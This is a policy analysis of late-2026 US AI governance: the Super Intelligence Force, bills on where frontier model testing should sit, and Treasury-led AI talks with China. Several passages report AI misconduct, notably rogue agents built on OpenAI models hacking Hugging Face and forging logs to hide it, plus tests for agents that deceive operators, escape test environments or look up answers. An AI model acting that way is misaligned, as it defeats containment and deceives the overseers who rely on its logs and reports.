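Eight days before The Information reported the plan for CAISI, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with a much wider remit. He said on Truth Social that it would coordinate the federal government's work to keep America ahead in AI. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* adds that it would build on the voluntary accord that technology companies had signed at the White House a few days earlier.

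The Force's charter tells it to plan for dangers that AI could create for the public. It must also guard against excessive regulation and "regulatory capture", according to *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The White House told AP in November that Trump had formally established the Force. Trump or a later president can dissolve it because Congress did not create it.

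Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. Clayton is a lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, and later served as the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan. The Senate confirmed him as intelligence director in July. The other people that Riley names are:

| Role | People |
|---|---|
| Vice chairs | Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer |
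| Members | Vice President JD Vance; Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| Outside advisers | Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; David Sacks, Trump's previous AI adviser |

Of the four leaders, only Ferguson runs an agency that regulates ordinary companies.

Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross are missing from both this list and the one in *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The lists may be incomplete, but if they are accurate, Trump gave no seat to the department that tests AI models and had just used export controls on two of them, or to either of the officials who were reportedly due to oversee CAISI.

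### The 120-day report

The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and, according to Ruberry, to determine what the federal government is responsible for. If that period began with Trump's announcement on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

The report will also cover how the government discloses security breaches. Riley said recommendations will follow on how agencies can respond better with the powers they already have. This suggests that Clayton does not plan to start by asking Congress for an AI regulator, which the White House opposed in March. Relying on existing powers could still bring significant changes, since Commerce showed in June how broadly it could use one.

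Clayton has already rejected a coordinated slowdown, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September to give developers more time to evaluate new models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. Clayton told CNBC, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," and told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

These views matter for CAISI because testing can produce reasons to delay a release. Clayton could oppose a general slowdown and still want a developer to fix one dangerous model before releasing it. But a test result that supports a general slowdown would go to an official who has publicly ruled one out.

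Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, AP reported. Sacks co-chairs that council and advises the Force, so the two reports may not be fully independent of each other.

### How the Force fits with the existing offices

Clayton can coordinate the other offices but has no general power to command them. The Force's creation did not change the statutes that govern ONCD, OSTP and Treasury. Its tasks do overlap with theirs, and with CAISI's:

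| Office | What it does on AI | Where the Force overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| ONCD | Advises the president on cybersecurity; reportedly shares oversight of CAISI | Plans for AI-enabled threats, which include cyberattacks |
| OSTP | Advises on science and technology; reportedly shares oversight of CAISI | Coordinates AI policy across the government |
| Treasury | Runs the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse for software flaws; helps build the classified test | Coordinates dealings with operators of critical infrastructure |
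| CAISI | Tests models; acts as industry's main government contact for testing | Coordinates dealings with AI companies |

The Force's overlap with CAISI comes from Trump's announcement. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the Force would coordinate the government's engagement with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The two roles can coexist if CAISI handles the technical work and the Force handles policy, but a company with a worrying test result might reasonably call either.

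The Force could be most useful in disputes between departments. If a dispute like the one reported between Bessent and Cairncross arose now, Clayton could call both sides together and propose a solution. Bessent would not have to accept it, but Clayton could quickly take the dispute to someone who could settle it, because the Force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

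It is less clear what the Force can do about the companies' promises. Trump asked the companies in September for "tremendous self-policing", and AP reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor them. The Force is a natural candidate to do the monitoring because Trump said it would build on the accord. But it would need technical staff to check whether a model behaves as its developer promised, and CAISI already has some.

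Clayton became acting National Cyber Director in November, when Cairncross left. If the reported plan for CAISI still stands, Cairncross's share in overseeing the centre has presumably passed to Clayton. Clayton, who is also the intelligence director, would then be helping to supervise some of the government's civilian AI testers while leading the task force that may use their results. That could be temporary, because he intends to hold the acting post only until the Senate confirms a successor.

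## Proposals for a permanent home for model testing

The White House could take closer control of CAISI partly because no statute specifies where the centre belongs or what it must do. The NSA director's role in testing rests on an executive order, which a later president could revoke. In August, lawmakers criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). Several bills would establish by law who tests frontier models, but they differ on who that should be.

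### Bills before Congress

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would require | Who would decide | Furthest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Senators Hawley and Blumenthal | Developers must take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying their most advanced systems | Energy Secretary | Introduced |
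| Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 3952 (February 2026) | Senators Young, Cantwell, Hickenlooper and Blackburn | CAISI writes voluntary standards; NIST and the Energy Department share testbeds | Developers choose whether to follow the standards | Introduced |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 (June 2026) | Representatives Obernolte, Foushee, Babin, Mann and Franklin | CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements | Developers choose whether to take part | Approved by the House Science Committee |
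| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July 2026) | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, with four others | Large developers undergo independent audits and report incidents | Commerce Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency | Referred to House committees |
| Senate leadership talks (September 2026) | Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | Developers take reasonable steps to prevent major harm | Commerce Secretary, with a role for federal courts | Talks stalled |
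| Cantwell framework (October 2026) | Senator Cantwell | Models meet NIST standards and undergo continuous testing | Not settled | Principles only |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | None announced | Private evaluators check developers and their models | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Under revision |

H.R. 9363 has got further than the other CAISI bills. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would keep the centre inside NIST and rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Developers' participation in testing would remain voluntary. The centre could run classified and unclassified tests for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear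 threats. It would have 180 days to publish a definition of the models it covers, whereas the threshold in Trump's June order is secret. It would have no power to regulate, and the law would expire after five years.

The committee put off the question of funding. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, double the 2026 allocation but less than the $28 million the administration requested for 2027. Obernolte called the figure in his own bill "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap of 15 on experts hired under special rules, who could earn as much as the vice president. Kratsios has also told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. If the bill passes, appropriators will still have to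 provide the money.

Obernolte and Trahan had put CAISI and the regulation of developers into a single discussion draft in early June. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, FedScoop reported.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, built on the part of that draft about regulating developers. Its requirements are tiered by developer size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. CAISI would certify the private organisations that audit large developers, and receive their reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion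 in property damage.

After an OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September and for new rules on containing models (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

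The Young–Cantwell bill would impose less on developers. Sen. Young's office says in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) that the bill would authorise CAISI to promote voluntary standards and create testbeds with the national laboratories. MeriTalk reports that a Senate committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024. Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also opens with a section on CAISI.

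Senate leaders considered a stronger measure in September. Negotiators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to an aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that they also wanted a power to block unsafe models. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

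Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Their 2025 act is the clearest alternative to housing testing at Commerce. It would put testing in the Energy Department and fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying a covered system without taking part. Another bipartisan Senate bill would have the defence secretary write reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

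Senator Maria Cantwell's framework may matter more next year than it did in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that she could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee if Democrats won the Senate in the midterms, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith note that Democrats will control both chambers from January. Under the framework, NIST would set the standards, and both government and outside groups would test models against them. An aide told Roll Call that penalties could be civil or criminal, but that the details would come later.

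### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, Anthropic called on Congress to require independent safety testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous ones, Quartz (2026) reported. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson said the draft represented the June proposals.

The draft leaves testing to private evaluators, who would register with Commerce. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and meet roughly the same thresholds for deaths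 and damage as in the FRONTIER Act.

Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court to stop the model, and no other agency or official could suspend one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public.

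Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved. Four months earlier, Commerce had sent a letter forcing it to withdraw two models, and a court hearing would have let it contest how serious Amazon's findings were. Judges are also better protected from political pressure than anyone in the executive branch.

The draft's weaknesses are in its provisions for testing. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available. Hashim does prefer the draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures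 and automated AI research.

Commerce would also have to make a case separate from the evaluator's findings. To do that quickly, it would need technical staff who had already examined the model. The draft would therefore make a capable government tester more necessary, even though it relies on private evaluators.

Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's language on overriding state laws, and its head of federal affairs suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. Many safety groups want a different approach. In a September letter, ARI (2026) and other organisations asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

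### Four possible homes

OpenAI's June policy framework proposed making a stronger CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under the proposal, CAISI would also measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. The main argument for CAISI is that developers trust it. Senator Budd called NIST's experts a "trusted resource" for American developers, and a company may be more willing to show its unfinished models and weakest safeguards to a civilian agency that cannot punish it. H.R. 9363 would strengthen that assurance by barring any government from regulating a company's activity using information the company gave CAISI about it.

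Supporters of the NSA can answer that hacking is the ability that first alarmed the government. The agency knows what skilled attackers can already do, so it can judge whether a model would add to that. It can also keep its tests secret, and Horizon notes that the NSA's AI Security Center belongs to a part of the agency that already works with defence contractors and other companies.

The Energy Department's laboratories have the broadest expertise. They employ many scientists, have evaluated AI models before and can run classified tests. They also do work for other agencies, so Congress could use them without putting the Energy Department in charge. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment", although Horizon says many people are sceptical. If Ball is right, a testing system built around the NSA would be short of the biology experts it most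 needed.

A testing office in the White House would be closest to the people who can organise a response. A dangerous result might require Treasury to warn banks, CISA to help hospitals and Commerce to restrict exports, and the White House can bring all three together. If the office had existed in June, Amazon would have known whom to call about the flaw in Anthropic's safeguards.

H.R. 9363 would give the White House much of the speed of running the tests itself without moving any testers. It would include CAISI's director in any White House process on AI policy and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and OSTP.

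### How they compare

The NSA has the strongest technical staff for hacking, and the laboratories have the strongest for weapons and the natural sciences. CAISI is much smaller, but it found serious flaws in a leading company's product. The White House has the weakest technical staff, since ONCD is small and has lost some of its few AI specialists. A testing office there would probably have to borrow experts from the other three.

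The NSA and the weapons laboratories handle classified information every day and already have secure places to work. H.R. 9363 would widen CAISI's mandate to include classified evaluations, but the centre would still need cleared staff and secure computers, which would be hard to fund with $20 million a year.

CAISI has the best record of getting companies to cooperate, since five leading developers have signed voluntary agreements with it. Anthropic also worked voluntarily with the Energy Department on a filter for nuclear misuse. Companies have dealt with intelligence agencies too. Parts of the intelligence community tested Mythos in April, and developers agreed in August to a process in which the NSA's director decides which models are covered. OpenAI and others would still prefer a civilian evaluator, so the evidence suggests that companies favor CAISI but are willing to work with the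 NSA.

CAISI is the only one of the four candidates that has published detailed scores for named commercial models, and it has reportedly stopped. Officials also told it to take down its May announcement of new testing agreements, according to one unnamed person in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). There is little reason to expect more openness from the other candidates. The NSA's threshold is classified, the White House has kept its testing framework private, and the best public account of the Energy Department's nuclear work with Anthropic came from the company.

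H.R. 9363 would not solve this problem. Under the bill, CAISI's director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to, and could not release any information from a developer without that developer's consent. CAISI could therefore keep reporting on downloadable Chinese models while American companies limited what it published about theirs. If Congress wants public results, it could require CAISI to publish a summary of every evaluation and let it leave out details that would help attackers or expose trade secrets.

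None of the four possible homes for model testing is well protected from political pressure. Commerce removed a CAISI director within days in April, and Trump dismissed the NSA's director, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025. White House staff work directly for the president. The laboratories are somewhat better protected because outside organisations run most of them for the Energy Department, so a president cannot simply dismiss their scientists. However, their money still comes largely from the government.

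A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish but might not protect the people who work there. Under H.R. 9363, the commerce secretary would choose the director, who would have no fixed term and no special protection from dismissal. Congress could add both, but a secretary who disliked the centre's results could still give it little money or few staff.

### Could they share the work?

Much of the testing can be divided by subject. Cantwell's committee aide suggested that national security experts should test whether a model can help design biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers might be better at checking whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. The TRAINS Taskforce already gives CAISI, the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories a way to work together.

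Suppose a developer builds a model that is unusually good at both hacking and biology. CAISI could receive it under an existing agreement, ask the NSA to run the secret hacking tests and send the biological ones to Lawrence Livermore. An outside group could test whether the model tries to escape. CAISI would then combine the results into one report for Commerce, the White House and the developer, and the developer would have negotiated only with CAISI.

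Splitting the work would put copies of a valuable unreleased model in several places, giving thieves more chances to steal it. Separate teams could also miss dangers that span their subjects, such as a model that breaks into a laboratory's computers and then uses the equipment there. Somebody has to look at the whole model and settle disagreements between testers. CAISI is the best candidate because it has the agreements and is not tied to one kind of threat, but it would need considerably more money and staff.

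The proposals are harder to reconcile on what happens after the tests. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model, while H.R. 9363 would bar the government from using information a developer had given CAISI as a basis for regulating the related activity. If both became law as written, a developer that had volunteered its model for testing could argue that the secretary had no right to rely on CAISI's results. Obernolte sponsors both bills. The bills would need a clear exception for emergencies, which might lead companies to share a little less.

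Britain already has something close to this shared arrangement. Its AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, under an elected minister, and has no statute of its own. The British government has said the institute draws on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of Britain's counterpart to the NSA. Developers voluntarily give the institute access to their models, and it continues to publish research.

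The institute is also much better funded than CAISI. An American industry association backing the Young–Cantwell bill said in a statement published by Sen. Young's office that the institute has ten times CAISI's staff and funding. The Associated Press and Transformer give smaller multiples. Britain's experience suggests that CAISI's place inside a department is not its main problem, since a civilian unit can work with intelligence agencies and still publish if ministers fund it and let it speak publicly.

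But that depends on the ministers. In February 2025 they changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute is also in an easier political position than CAISI, because most of the leading companies whose models it tests are American. Commerce is supposed to promote those companies, so an embarrassing result is more awkward for Lutnick than for a British minister.

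## Who speaks for the United States in AI talks with China

A dangerous AI model built in either the United States or China could do damage in the other country. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discusses these risks with Beijing on behalf of the United States. Under President Biden, the National Security Council and the State Department had that job.

| Talks | American side | Chinese side | What happened on AI |
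|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | National Security Council and State Department | Foreign Ministry, supported by other agencies | First official talks; no joint statement |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Trump | Xi Jinping | Leaders agreed to start a dialogue |
| Video call, July 2026 | Bessent; Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative | Vice Premier He Lifeng | Not among the reported topics |
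| New York, 20 September 2026 | Bessent and Greer | He Lifeng; Li Chenggang, a trade negotiator | US proposed an alert system |
| Washington summit, 23–25 September 2026 | Trump | Xi | Dialogue and incident channel announced |
| Shenzhen summit, 19 November 2026 | Trump; Bessent also made the trip | Xi | Statements on human control of AI |

### From Geneva to Beijing

The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra, a White House aide, and Seth Center of the State Department to the Geneva talks, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say this mismatch caused the discussion to drift into politics and trade. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China,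 and the Chinese objected to American limits on AI chips. Each government published its own account afterwards.

At their last meeting, in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no official AI talks until well into Trump's second term.

Trump met Xi in Beijing in mid-May 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue. Geopolitechs noted that the White House had not formally announced one by then.

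Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails but that it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other".

### How AI joined the trade talks

In July Bessent and Greer spoke to He Lifeng by video for more than an hour to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent's written statement, in Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*, covers rare earths, farm goods and two planned boards on trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

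The administration at one point planned separate AI talks. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported on 4 September that Bessent would lead the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. Two unnamed sources told Chen that He Lifeng might sit opposite Bessent, but that China was also considering Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Communist Party's top committee who coordinates policy on technology, AI and chips. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Yin Hejun, China's science minister, might also attend. The Americans wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and complain about Chinese companies distilling American models. They had also suggested asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information.

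A Treasury spokesperson told Reuters that the two sides "may meet in October". AI came up earlier, on 20 September, during trade talks at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Bessent proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

China's official account, as reprinted in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the meeting as "consultations on economic and trade issues". It covers AI in one sentence at the end and does not mention Bessent's proposal. None of the four participants named in these accounts is an AI specialist. Working-level teams continued into the next day, but their members have not been publicly named.

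Xi arrived in Washington three days later. On the afternoon of 25 September, as the visit ended, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and the incident channel.

### What the two governments put in writing

According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also "agreed to establish" a channel for incidents.

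China's version is very close to the US one. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) describes an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, a next round in November and a channel for AI-related incidents. The two governments evidently coordinated their accounts of this meeting, though they often publish conflicting ones.

The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, kept calling it AI. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit, Xi refers to "artificial intelligence" and Trump to "super intelligence".

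Several other commitments rest on what officials said aloud or in speeches:

| Commitment | American source | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI | White House fact sheet | Matches |
| A channel for serious incidents | White House fact sheet | Matches |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent's speech of 10 November | Not in Xinhua's reports of the September outcomes or the Shenzhen meeting |
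| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent on CNBC, 20 November | Xi said AI should stay "under human control"; no mention of military decisions |

Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was an American expectation for future talks, which China may not share.

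After the Washington summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had described the purpose differently. He said the leaders agreed to use the AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Preventing misuse could mean sharing tests, but it could equally mean police cooperation against online fraud.

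The Shenzhen summit produced the vaguest results. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", without saying what these are. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks. Neither article describes a separate session of the new dialogue, although it was due to meet in November.

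The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions and called this one of the trip's major achievements. Xinhua, as cited in Xiong, reported Xi as saying only that AI should always remain under human control.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Bessent does not say in either version whether a person must approve each attack or only launch the operation.

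The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower but clearer, and the White House announced it at the time. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that even that statement was not a formal agreement, because each country would have kept humans in control regardless of what the other did. The same may be true of the Shenzhen understanding. The Department of War would also be responsible for carrying out that understanding, and Bessent has no authority over the department.

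Separately, the two militaries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed they would speed up this work. The memorandum could help if an AI system caused a military accident, but Xinhua lists it apart from the AI dialogue.

### Why Treasury leads

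The simplest explanation is that Bessent was already talking to He Lifeng. They had run the trade negotiations together, and Chen calls He Lifeng Bessent's "protocol counterpart", the official of equal rank he would normally meet. Adding AI to their agenda was easier than creating a new delegation and persuading China to send someone senior to meet it.

China also wanted quick progress. According to Chen's sources, Chinese officials saw the AI talks as a major result for the September summit. Bessent and He Lifeng were already preparing it. Bessent's domestic work on the risks from Mythos gave him a further claim to speak for the United States.

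Bessent's authority to lead the talks comes from the president. He said Trump had directed the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

Others have also talked to China about AI. Kratsios met Yin at a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina at the start of September and called the meeting "great". Bessent called his exchanges on AI at a G20 finance meeting that week "limited". Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI, had been sounding out Chinese officials about American proposals, according to one of Chen's sources.

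### What the State Department controls

The State Department normally handles diplomacy. Under federal law, the Secretary of State conducts the negotiations that the president entrusts to the department, as the president directs, so the president can send someone else. Treasury officials, for example, have long negotiated tax treaties.

State has more control over binding agreements. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 forbids any part of the government to conclude an international agreement without first consulting the Secretary of State. The department handles this through its Circular 175 process. An agency that wants to negotiate sends a request explaining the proposed agreement and the legal authority for it. The secretary, or a senior official with delegated power, can then authorise the agency to negotiate, to sign, or both. One authorisation can cover a class of similar agreements.

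If Bessent and He Lifeng wanted a binding agreement to report AI incidents within 24 hours, Treasury could negotiate the text but would have to consult State before signing it. State's lawyers would check that the wording created only the obligations the government intended. They might also ask how an American official could promise to report an incident that a private company had not yet disclosed.

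The arrangements announced so far probably did not need this process. The September texts are parallel announcements, and their published wording does not suggest a legally binding duty. But since 2023 the Case-Zablocki Act has covered some non-binding documents that could significantly affect foreign policy. The State Department must send these to Congress and publish them, with some exceptions. A signed document on how the incident channel works might qualify, which would let the public see its terms.

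Little is known about the State Department's part in the talks. The department did not respond when Reuters asked about them in September. As of June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was also acting national security adviser, so he headed both institutions that had led the American side in Geneva. Trump nevertheless chose Bessent to lead the talks. Rubio can still influence policy in White House meetings, and the State Department runs the American embassy in Beijing.

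### The negotiators need testers

Bessent can agree that the two countries should share testing methods, but unlike CAISI and the NSA, the Treasury is not known to have much experience testing frontier models.

CAISI's staff could easily share some of what they know. The center has already published its formula for combining test scores, and staff could explain how they catch a model looking up answers online. Explaining how American testers get a model to show its full hacking ability would be more sensitive. It would help China find out which of its models are dangerous, but it might also help China's intelligence services get better attacks out of those models.

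Someone who understands the method would have to decide what to say. CAISI could judge which techniques are already common knowledge, and the NSA would have to protect its classified test. Kratsios's office, OSTP, could help coordinate them. No public evidence shows that CAISI or the NSA has joined the talks. The closest known link between the talks and any of the three offices is Kratsios's possible attendance in September.

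CAISI would also be an awkward participant in the talks, because its job includes looking for backdoors in Chinese models. Chinese officials might suspect its staff of collecting intelligence, and American officials would have the same worry about Chinese testers.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Companies, universities and specialist groups know most about the risks, while governments have the power to make policy and manage a crisis. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes a joint technical group that meets regularly. MacCarthy and Schonander also want each delegation to combine senior officials with technical experts. In Geneva, only the American side brought such experts. In New York, both sides sent economic negotiators, so the delegations matched better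 but may have had less technical expertise.

### Who would operate the incident channel?

Nobody has said publicly who speaks for the United States in AI talks with China. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not name who would staff the channel or explain what would follow an alert. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) had found in September that it was also unclear which incidents would qualify.

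The channel may have been little more than an idea when the leaders endorsed it. On 3 October, a week after the fact sheet, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described a system that the United States would propose.

The missing details would matter in an emergency. In July, nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide it. If agents like these broke into the computers of a Chinese port, China might mistake it for an attack by the US government. OpenAI would first have to discover the break-in and tell someone in Washington, and its first warning might be wrong if the agents had forged the logs. The person in Washington would then have to decide whether the break-in was serious enough to report to China, work out how much to reveal, and reach a Chinese official who could stop a retaliation.

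Several American offices could run the channel:

- Treasury has the relationship with He Lifeng, but its job is not to handle international emergencies.
- CISA and the NSA know more about computer break-ins, though China would be wary of taking calls from an American spy agency.
- ONCD could coordinate the response from the White House, but its staff is small.
- The State Department has the most relevant practical experience, because its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center has exchanged notices with Moscow around the clock since the Cold War. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use that link for cyber incidents too.

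Xiao suggests starting with named contacts in the relevant agencies of each country, which could later grow into a permanent crisis line. This would be quicker than building a new centre, but Washington would still have to choose an agency, and American responsibility for AI incidents is divided.

### Should Treasury lead?

Bessent's main advantage is that he can take a proposal to Trump, and He Lifeng is senior enough to take one to Xi. The American side had more technical expertise at the Geneva talks, but those talks produced no joint project and did not resume under Biden. The trade channel also gives the two governments regular reasons to meet. It kept working in July even as a source familiar with the talks accused China of causing "chaos".

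The main disadvantage of having Bessent lead the talks is that AI safety shares an agenda with tariffs, rare earths and farm goods. A negotiator who needs agreements on all of them may be tempted to trade one for another. For example, China might offer to delay releasing a model that is good at hacking in return for better chips. Bessent might also respond less firmly to a Chinese AI incident to save a deal on soybeans, and the public probably wouldn't find out.

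Chips are the most obvious thing to trade. China has long wanted the United States to relax its export controls, and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was at both the Beijing and Washington summits. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the dialogue should avoid any such trade. They want each country to share what it knows about risks and adopt safeguards for its own reasons, instead of bargaining over them. They note that Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who favours tighter chip controls, also wants to keep those controls out of the safety talks.

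There is no public evidence so far that the administration has offered China chips in return for cooperation on AI safety. Greer said in September that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the negotiations. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. That timing would be surprising if the administration were making such an offer.

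The division of power in Washington also gives some protection, because Commerce issues chip export licences and Bessent cannot approve them. He had voiced differences with Lutnick over chip restrictions, but after Shenzhen he played them down and said everyone was following Trump's instructions. But Trump can direct both secretaries, so he would decide on any trade between chips and safety, whichever department led the talks.

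Treasury's other powers could also hinder the talks. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards, according to Xiao. Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The November chip rules went against that advice, but the summit still took place.

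Moving the AI talks to the State Department would not fully protect them either. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, China suspended climate talks and several military dialogues with the United States, none of which were part of the trade talks. China can punish the United States by suspending any talks Washington values, although including AI in the trade talks adds the risk that a tariff dispute will disrupt it.

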